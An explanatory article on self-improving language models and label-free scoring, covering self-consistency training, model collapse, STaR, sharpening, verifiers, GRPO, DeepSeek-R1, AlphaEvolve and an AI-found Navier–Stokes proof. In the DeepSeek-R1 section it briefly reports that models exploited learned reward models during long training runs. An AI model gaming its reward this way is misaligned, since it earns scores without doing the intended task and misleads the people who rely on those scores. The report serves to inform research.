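# Can language models improve themselves, and can AI scientists test hypotheses without human labels?

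## What is a self-improving language model, and what counts as a human label?

A self-improving language model trains on material it produced itself. It writes answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An AI scientist is a language model that uses tools to run a similar cycle on hypotheses and experiments. People usually supply much of the score, by marking answers or writing down the correct ones. Both kinds of system raise the question of what can replace human scoring and how far that replacement should be trusted.

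*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly raises its own capabilities "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision". This definition allows a proof checker, a test suite or a second model to take part, as long as the process runs automatically once someone has started it.

### How a language model learns

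A language model predicts text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To write, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The draw is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers on different attempts, and self-training depends on this variation. The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

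Training begins with pre-training, which takes weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model that is good at continuing text. Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences among outputs or, for mathematics and code, it can come from a program that checks the answer.

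Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so the student's gains don't count as self-improvement. It works well and takes little compute, but the stronger model must already exist, so distillation alone cannot improve the best models. Experiments on self-training have to distinguish between gains from a stronger model's outputs and gains from the model's own.

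### The loop, worked on a restaurant bill

Most self-training methods share four steps: generate, score, select and update. An arithmetic question from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all four. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend?

The model first generates several worked solutions (three in the printed example). The first adds the appetizer to the entrees to get $90, then multiplies by 1.2 to get $108. The second leaves out the appetizer and tips on $80, which gives $96. The third calculates the $18 tip separately and also gets $108. The answers are scored by vote, and $108 wins two to one. The selection step keeps the two solutions that end in $108 and discards the other. The update step fine-tunes the model on the kept solutions, including their reasoning,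 which makes similar reasoning more likely on similar questions.

Nobody supplied the answer 108. Huang and colleagues ran this procedure on a model with 540 billion weights, drawing 32 solutions for each question. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both scores come from sampling several answers to each test question and taking the most common one.

Changing only the scoring step gives a quite different method. If a teacher had written 108 in an answer key, the score would come from comparing each answer with the key. If a program evaluated 1.2 × (10 + 4 × 20), the score would come from exact calculation, though someone or something must first turn the English into the formula. With voting, if two of the three attempts had left out the appetizer, $96 would have won and the update would have reinforced the mistake. Huang and colleagues knew this could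 happen, but they observed that on GSM8K's training questions, answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right. Wrong winners tended to have few votes behind them and so added few bad examples.

A scientific investigation has the same form. The investigator proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment that scores it, keeps what survives and revises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small example. The company gives each new release of its language model, Claude, some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Each rewrite is a guess about what slows the program down, and timing the new version tests that guess. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached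 about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Unlike in the restaurant example, the model's weights don't change. The code and the record of earlier attempts carry over from one round to the next.

Self-training is older than these methods. Researchers had already used trained classifiers to label unlabelled data and then trained them further on those labels, and Huang and colleagues relate their own work to this research. Another precedent was AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining the winner. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) took AlphaZero as their inspiration but noted that programming has no such obvious winning condition. They therefore had the model write puzzles as code, so that a Python interpreter could check proposed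 solutions. A few months earlier, in *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had presented what they believed to be the first technique that let a pre-trained language model improve itself repeatedly. Their model wrote out its reasoning, and they trained it on the reasoning that reached a known correct answer. It began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit addition. After 16 rounds it averaged 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without the written reasoning.

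### What the loop can change

The update step can change the model's weights, the scaffold around the model, or the research that produces the next model. A scaffold is the code, tools, memory and standing instructions that turn a model into an agent, a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. One remedy is to add a line to its standing instructions telling it to run the tests first. This changes the scaffold but not the weights, and anyone can read the line and delete it. Another remedy is to change the rule that picks training examples so that it includes more corrected cases of this mistake. The next round of training then changes the weights. An agent might also revise the procedure it uses to change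 such rules, for instance by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise this procedure and then use the revised version in later rounds.

Work on how to train models belongs with research. A model that finds a faster training method may not change itself, and the benefit goes to its successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe such gains as accumulating across systems rather than within one. They also count the evaluator, meaning whatever does the scoring, as a separate object of improvement. If the evaluator is a model, though, improving it again means changing weights or instructions.

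### Where people remain

A human label is a person's verdict on a particular output, or a person's answer to a particular question, that is used for training or testing. People also shape a self-training run in at least five other ways, but these don't count as labels because they don't judge a particular output or answer a particular question.

- People wrote most of the pre-training text. It includes textbooks, worked examples and a great deal of criticism that tells good work from bad, so a model that "teaches itself" arithmetic has already processed plenty of arithmetic.
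- People usually choose the problems. Huang and colleagues used existing question sets and a few worked examples written by hand. Haluptzok and colleagues let the model invent its puzzles, but started it from 155 training puzzles and five demonstrations.
- Somebody builds the verifier, the program or instrument that scores an output, and decides that passing it counts as success.
- When a model does the grading, somebody typically writes its instructions. In a project of April 2026, Anthropic left agents to investigate whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, yet "humans still chose the problem and created the scoring rubric".
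- Somebody decides when to stop. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds because more would have cost a lot for a modest gain. Zelikman and colleagues ran until performance levelled off and reported the best results, which requires a test with known answers.

Training "without human labels" removes the answer key and the rater but leaves the rest of the human contribution in place. Researchers can automate more of it. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model writes the problems and an interpreter supplies the answers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the model write both questions and answers, and acknowledges that removing people also removes quality control, since a model can write an ambiguous question and answer it with full confidence. The method therefore has the model solve each question again, without the notes it used to write the question, and checks whether it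 reaches the same answer.

The definition leaves some borderline cases. A grading rubric reflects human judgement but is not a label, because it applies to every output at once. When developers use a model trained on human preferences as a judge, its scores depend on thousands of earlier human judgements, even if no person looks at the new outputs. Huang and colleagues trained without answers but measured the gain against GSM8K's answer key, so their result is label-free in training but not in evaluation. This distinction hardly matters for school word problems, but it matters a good deal for a new scientific hypothesis, which has no answer key. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the work they surveyed, scoring is automatic but a person still audits the outcome.

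### Five substitutes for a human label

If no person marks the output, something else has to score it. Chen and colleagues observe that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Most of these substitutes fall into five kinds.

| Substitute | Where the score comes from | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A proof checker, interpreter or test suite accepts or rejects the output | Whether the formal statement or the tests capture what people wanted |
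| Agreement or confidence | Many of the model's own attempts share an answer, or the model gives it a high probability | Whether the answer is true |
| The model's judgement | A model reads the output and grades it | Whether the grader is competent, and fair to work other than its own |
| Prediction of unseen data | A hypothesis forecasts data that played no part in forming it | Whether the mechanism behind the forecast is right |
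| Physical measurement | An instrument records what happens in an experiment | Whether the reading means what the hypothesis takes it to mean |

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest, then running code, then judgement by trained models, with agreement and confidence at the bottom. In their reading of the literature, researchers have shown stronger self-improvement with stronger signals, although they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks scientific checks by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. Proof assistants again come first, followed by tests on held-out data (data set aside beforehand), then physical instruments and simulators, and finally the model's own opinion.

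Weak signals, such as a model's grades, are still used because they apply to almost anything, including essays, which a proof checker can't assess. Goals therefore divide roughly into verifiable ones, which an exact check or a measurement can confirm, and unverifiable ones, such as a good essay or an important idea, which only judgement can assess.

### Counting success: pass@1 and pass@k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single accuracy figure may not show how many problems it can solve when given several attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

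*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes two models that both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but only the first scores higher when given more attempts. This could happen if the first model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the others. With ten attempts, the first model's score rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, and the second's stays at 0.5. The first model can solve nearly every problem, but unreliably, so there are many correct solutions that training could make more frequent.

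In practice researchers draw a larger batch of n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948. Subtracting the tenth power of the observed failure rate from 1 gives 0.944, which is slightly too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends the formula because this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

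A model can reach a high pass@k by guessing. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94, and *Beyond Pass@k* warns of the same effect in mathematics problems whose answers come from a small range of numbers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds" its performance after training.

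Pass@k scores also depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Haluptzok and colleagues reported that a model with 2.7 billion weights went from solving 7.5% of test puzzles to 20.6% after training on its own verified puzzles, and to 38.2% after training on verified puzzles from Codex, a stronger model, so the last figure includes distillation. All three figures are pass@100, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

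## How can a model learn from text it wrote itself?

A language model's answers come from its weights, so training it on those answers can look like photocopying a photocopy. Information theory has an exact form of this objection, the data processing inequality. Let W stand for the facts about the world that matter, X for text that depends on those facts, and Y for anything a program computes from X. Then

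I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the inequality for every transformation of X, random or not. A model's weights are a transformation of its training text and its answers are a transformation of the weights. Retraining on the answers adds another link to the same chain. Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about the world unless something ties them to it, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out.

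The inequality is a theorem, so the only question is whether it applies. It assumes that nothing else enters the chain, and an answer key or a laboratory instrument breaks that assumption. It also ignores the work needed to use the information one has. A sudoku grid with a single solution already determines that solution, so by this measure filling in the blank squares adds no information, even though it may take a person an hour. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* traces this discrepancy to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. When the observer's computation is limited, computing can produce information that was previously inaccessible to them.

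### Training on everything the model writes

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and trains on all its answers. On average, 20% of those answers are right, so learning to match them perfectly would leave its accuracy at 20%. But any particular set of answers will differ a little from the average, and these differences affect rare outputs most. An output with a probability of 1% is absent from a set of 100 outputs 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model that exactly copied the frequencies in a set without that output would never produce it again.

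In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this loss, which they call model collapse, over many generations of models. Rare outputs disappear first. Later the outputs vary little and bear little resemblance to the original data. If each generation exactly copies the frequencies in a finite sample from the previous one, the process must end with one output repeated forever, since a lost output can't return. The team also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on real Wikipedia text, which cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Each later generation trained on text from the one before, and its predictions of real text got worse. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the damage was minor.

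Models trained on generated text mostly avoid getting worse if the original data stays in the training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The larger dataset doesn't explain this, because purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly.

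In linear regression, replacing the old data with generated data adds the same amount of error every round, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates instead, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total error stays below about 1.64 times the error from the first round. Accumulation worked less well for an image model, whose error still rose slowly and whose generated faces lost details such as glasses.

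How serious this is depends on what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed for a regression problem that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. This limits further improvement, but it is different from performance getting steadily worse. *Position* (2025), a critique of the collapse literature, calculates that in the idealised copying process the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. With a million samples per round, that means millions of rounds, though rare outputs can vanish much sooner.

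### What selection adds

Suppose the model that is right 20% of the time has a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. The model then trains on 42 answers, 43% of which are right. If it imitates them perfectly, its accuracy rises from 20% to 43%, even though the verifier accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

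Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43% accuracy. If the verifier kept the same error rates, a second round would raise accuracy to 69% and a third to 87%. But verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. If this one accepted the same wrong answers every time, a second round would remove none of them, and accuracy would stay at 43%.

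Repeated sampling also helps, because it can produce correct answers that the model rarely gives. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, 256 samples will include at least one correct answer 92% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A verifier that recognises the correct answer can select it for training, and the model can learn to give it routinely. But the verifier has to be strict, since the one above would pass about 76 wrong answers from those 256 samples along with two or three right ones.

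In an experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unselected synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had trained on, did worse than the generator. When a good enough verifier selected the examples, the trained model did better than the generator. In some settings, training on a verified subset of synthetic data has even worked better than training on a full human-written dataset, according to work reviewed in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026).

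### STaR: selection with an answer key

The STaR method of Zelikman and colleagues uses the known answers twice, as a filter and as hints:

1. Show the model a few worked examples (typically ten), then have it write reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the reasoning that reaches the known correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, supply the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, keep it and delete the hint.
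4. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the resulting model until accuracy stops rising.

The hints are there because a failed question otherwise teaches the model nothing, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones.

STaR avoids the information objection by using outside information, since people wrote all of the answers, though very little of the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the answer key for the 9,741 training questions contains at most 9,741 × log₂5 ≈ 22,600 bits, or less than three kilobytes. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 72.5% after STaR. Fine-tuning it to give the answers directly, without reasoning, reached only 60.0%, so the key helped more when it was used to filter the model's reasoning than when the model was trained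 only to reproduce the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the gain was modest, from 5.8% with direct fine-tuning to 10.7% with STaR.

The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. A random guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin to improve this way, even on addition. The method can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and *EpiCaR* (2026) describes this effect as often large for STaR.

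### When the model marks its own answers

Without an answer key, the model may have to supply the verdicts itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that measures how much this could help. Let J(f) be the average true score of answers from a generator f. A verifier g assigns its own score û to each answer, and a function w turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Selection produces a new distribution, f[w(û)], in which each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times its weight. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain:

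gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

In the example above, the gap is 43 − 20 = 23 percentage points. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question and then averages over questions. For a single question with the numbers above, the relative gap is 23/80, or 29%.

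A positive gap leads to improvement only if the model's answers vary, its verdicts correlate with whether those answers are correct, and training closely reproduces the distribution of selected answers. The new model then improves by at least the gap minus any loss from imperfect imitation.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on several families of base models, drawing 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, when the model reasoned before grading, the relative gap rose with the computation used in pre-training. Each tenfold increase in computation seemed to add about the same amount, though the amount differed between families. This constant increase is a conjecture from a handful of models, and the absolute gap showed no such trend. With nearly every verification method, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems.

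Verification also has to be easier for the model than generation. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one that answered 41% correctly. A model that has not learned a fact has little basis for checking it. Even a task that is easy to check in theory may be hard for a particular model to check. Checking a filled sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained from selecting among their own answers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8%, and selection added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' pre-training data contained many examples of mathematics being marked but few of sudoku being marked.

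Repeating the process shrank the gap quickly, almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, at a similar rate in models of different sizes. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so single attempts became more reliable while correct answers became less varied. Separate experiments test whether self-training ever adds abilities.

### Sharpening: making the favourite answer more likely

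*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a good answer may be a model's most likely complete response but still be hard to reach one token at a time. Suppose a response starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A leads to ten equally likely endings, and B leads to one particular ending 90% of the time. Choosing the most likely token at each step starts with A and produces a response with a probability of 6%, while the most likely response starting with B has a probability of 36%. Finding the most likely complete response is computationally intractable in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

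Sharpening is training that moves a model towards the responses it already rates highest. The theory uses the simplest possible rating, the logarithm of the response's probability under the original model π:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

A model counts as sharpened if, on nearly all questions, it puts most of its probability on the original model's most likely response. One way to sharpen a model is to draw many responses to each question, keep the most likely one and fine-tune on it. Another is reinforcement learning with r as the reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Ideally, the second method produces a model whose response probabilities are proportional to π(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

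With β = 1, every probability is squared and then rescaled. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy rises by 16 points if the first response is right, without anyone supplying an answer, but falls if the second is right. The proofs concern how efficiently training can reach the model's most likely response, and they assume that this response is a good one.

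Sample efficiency depends on coverage, the average over questions x of 1/π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability of the model's most likely response, y*. If that probability is 1% for every question, coverage is 100. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows at least in proportion to coverage, up to logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of many samples comes close to this limit, provided the model can represent the selected distribution. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can avoid the dependence on coverage, but it needs further assumptions about the structure of the models and a clear margin in probability between the two most likely responses.

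In experiments, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the likeliest of 50 responses raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 19% compared with the original model picking the likeliest token at each step. The gain on GSM8K was under 2%. These figures are favourable because the team fine-tuned only those combinations of model and task that had looked promising, and reported the best point in each run. In other cases, choosing the likeliest from a larger number of responses reduced accuracy. Sometimes the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness, and sometimes the likeliest response was a short one that skipped the reasoning.

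### Why the gains level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, modelled the course of a whole training run. Their model tracks two uncertainties. U_s is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary response, and U_v is the same average for responses the model selects from several attempts, using its own grades and probabilities. Lower values count as better. The difference between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives both down:

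dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The model assumes that selection starts out ahead (G > 0) and that ordinary responses improve faster than selected ones (α > β). The gap then closes exponentially:

G(t) ≈ (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k

As the gap closes, U_s levels off at its starting value minus α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k). For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and b = 0, and U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.7, the initial gap is 0.3. U_s then falls by 0.6, and both uncertainties end at 0.4. Ordinary responses end up better than the selected ones were at the start because selection also improved, but the total gain is a fixed multiple of the initial gap.

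For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds of training. Accuracy on the MATH training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The fit is better evidence for the predicted shape than for the mechanism, since many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. Uncertainty is also a risky proxy for ability, because training a model on its most likely responses will tend to lower its uncertainty whether those responses are right or wrong.

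Accuracy may also fall with further training rather than level off. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own questions and trains on its most common answers. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and was declining from round 9. They also fitted a small model to each round's text and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. This measure of novelty reached zero in round 3, before accuracy peaked, so it is useful as a warning. However, a high score can reflect new mistakes as well as new knowledge.

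### When the verifier brings in outside information

Except for the definition of the gap, the last three subsections concern internal-only training, in which every score comes from the model itself. An outside verifier changes which answers are selected. In the squaring example, the right answer became less likely because it was the model's second choice. A verifier with access to the truth could raise its probability from 30% towards 100%. The model still has to sample the right answer at least once, so coverage still matters, but it is now coverage of right answers rather than of the model's favourites.

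The verifier also has to be good enough for the generator it checks. Song and colleagues used the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights to mark answers from the version with half a billion. Selecting answers by those marks improved the small model's results by 24.9 points, compared with 3.4 when it marked its own answers. When the small model marked the large model's answers, selection made the results 4.1 points worse.

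In Sun and colleagues' equations, outside information lowers U_v, which reopens the gap and moves the plateau. To test this, they replaced some of the selected training answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B finished 3.4 points higher on MATH than with self-training alone, but 0.8 points lower on GSM8K, where DeepSeek's answers were no better than Llama's own selected answers. The extra gain on MATH includes distillation from the stronger model. Introducing the outside answers early, late or evenly changed the results by about two points at most.

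An outside verifier can also be consistently wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this case for linear regression. Filtering reduces the random scatter in the synthetic data but can pull the model towards the verifier's bias. Whether a round of training helps depends on the size of that bias, how strictly the verifier filters, and how much synthetic data there is.

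## How far can a loop go when a program can check the answer?

An exact verifier is a program, such as a proof checker or code interpreter, whose result does not depend on the model being trained. The model may grow more confident in a wrong answer, but the verifier will still reject it. Such programs also run fast enough and use little enough compute to check millions of attempts. Developers can update the model's weights by rewarding attempts that pass, or leave the weights unchanged and have the model keep trying until an attempt passes.

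### Rewarding answers that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training in which a fixed rule computes the reward. Typically the rule compares an answer with the known correct one or runs the model's code, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Training then looks for weights that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

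where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to question x, E is the average over questions and responses, and KL measures how far the model π has moved from a reference model π_ref. The constant β sets the penalty for moving. Sharpening has an objective of the same form, except that its reward is the model's own log-probability.

A verdict on one response doesn't show whether that response was better or worse than the model's usual standard. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the update rule behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes the standard from the model's other attempts at the same question. The model writes a group of responses, the checker scores each one, and response i receives an advantage of

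A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If 7 of 8 are right, each right answer gets only +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65. An answer of the rarer kind always has the stronger effect.

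If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Even with 16 attempts, a model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each try will fail every time in 85% of cases (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), so questions far beyond its ability contribute little to training, however accurate the checker is.

GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase the group's average of

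min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

minus the KL penalty. The ratio ρ_i is the response's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, and the clip function keeps that ratio within a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, for example, a right answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This stops one lucky group from pulling the model too far before it writes fresh attempts.

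### DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential public demonstration of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a version named R1-Zero, it started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. A rule checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a compiler ran contest programs against prepared test cases. A second reward went to responses that kept their reasoning and their answer in separate marked sections. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million in total.

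On AIME 2024, an American high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers, average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. During training, the model wrote longer responses and reviewed its steps more often, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The rise in pass@1 could mean that the model gained new abilities or that it used existing ones more reliably.

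R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, faults that its rewards did not penalize. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, more fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team had not used learned rewards like these on reasoning tasks because models exploited them in long training runs. Even on general tasks, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

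The mathematics training still relied on human labels, since every question needed a known answer. He et al. consider this the method's bottleneck because harder questions cost more to answer, and few people can reliably answer the hardest ones.

A proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows. To train AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, Google DeepMind used one model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and earned a reward when Lean accepted the result. Even a bad translation could be useful practice, because it was still a definite claim to prove or disprove. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024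 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand.

### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, looks for better programs without training the model that writes them.

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
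2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other good programs and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a block of code to find and a block to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator. It can start with quick tests so that bad candidates don't use up much computing time.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, and the cycle starts again.

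One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the kissing problem, which involves finding the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, which you can see by arranging coins on a table. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A program can check the new arrangement very quickly by testing about 175,000 pairs of spheres for overlap. This check proves that 593 spheres fit, but it doesn't rule out a larger number.

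AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Such searches depend on a check that costs almost nothing. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast these searches with biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

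TTT-Discover, a successor from January 2026, changes the model's weights by running reinforcement learning on the single problem it is trying to solve. Its objective favours the best attempt over the average one. Using an openly available OpenAI model, its developers improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers. They also produced code for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries in a competition. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. The training is a way of searching, since the developers want the solution and have little use for the specialised model that found it.

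### Open problems solved in 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were applying the same method of many attempts and an exact check to famous open problems. The best documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

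According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff chose the problem. On September 1 they heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set an internal model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem, some asking for a proof and some for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further trained version of the model and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

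A group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof in about 88 hours. It describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

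The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, which allow an outside force on the fluid, while A and B do not. Anyone can run the Lean proof, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that no formalisation can show where the ideas came from. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with both companies' models. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. It said in its announcement that it was possible, though unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

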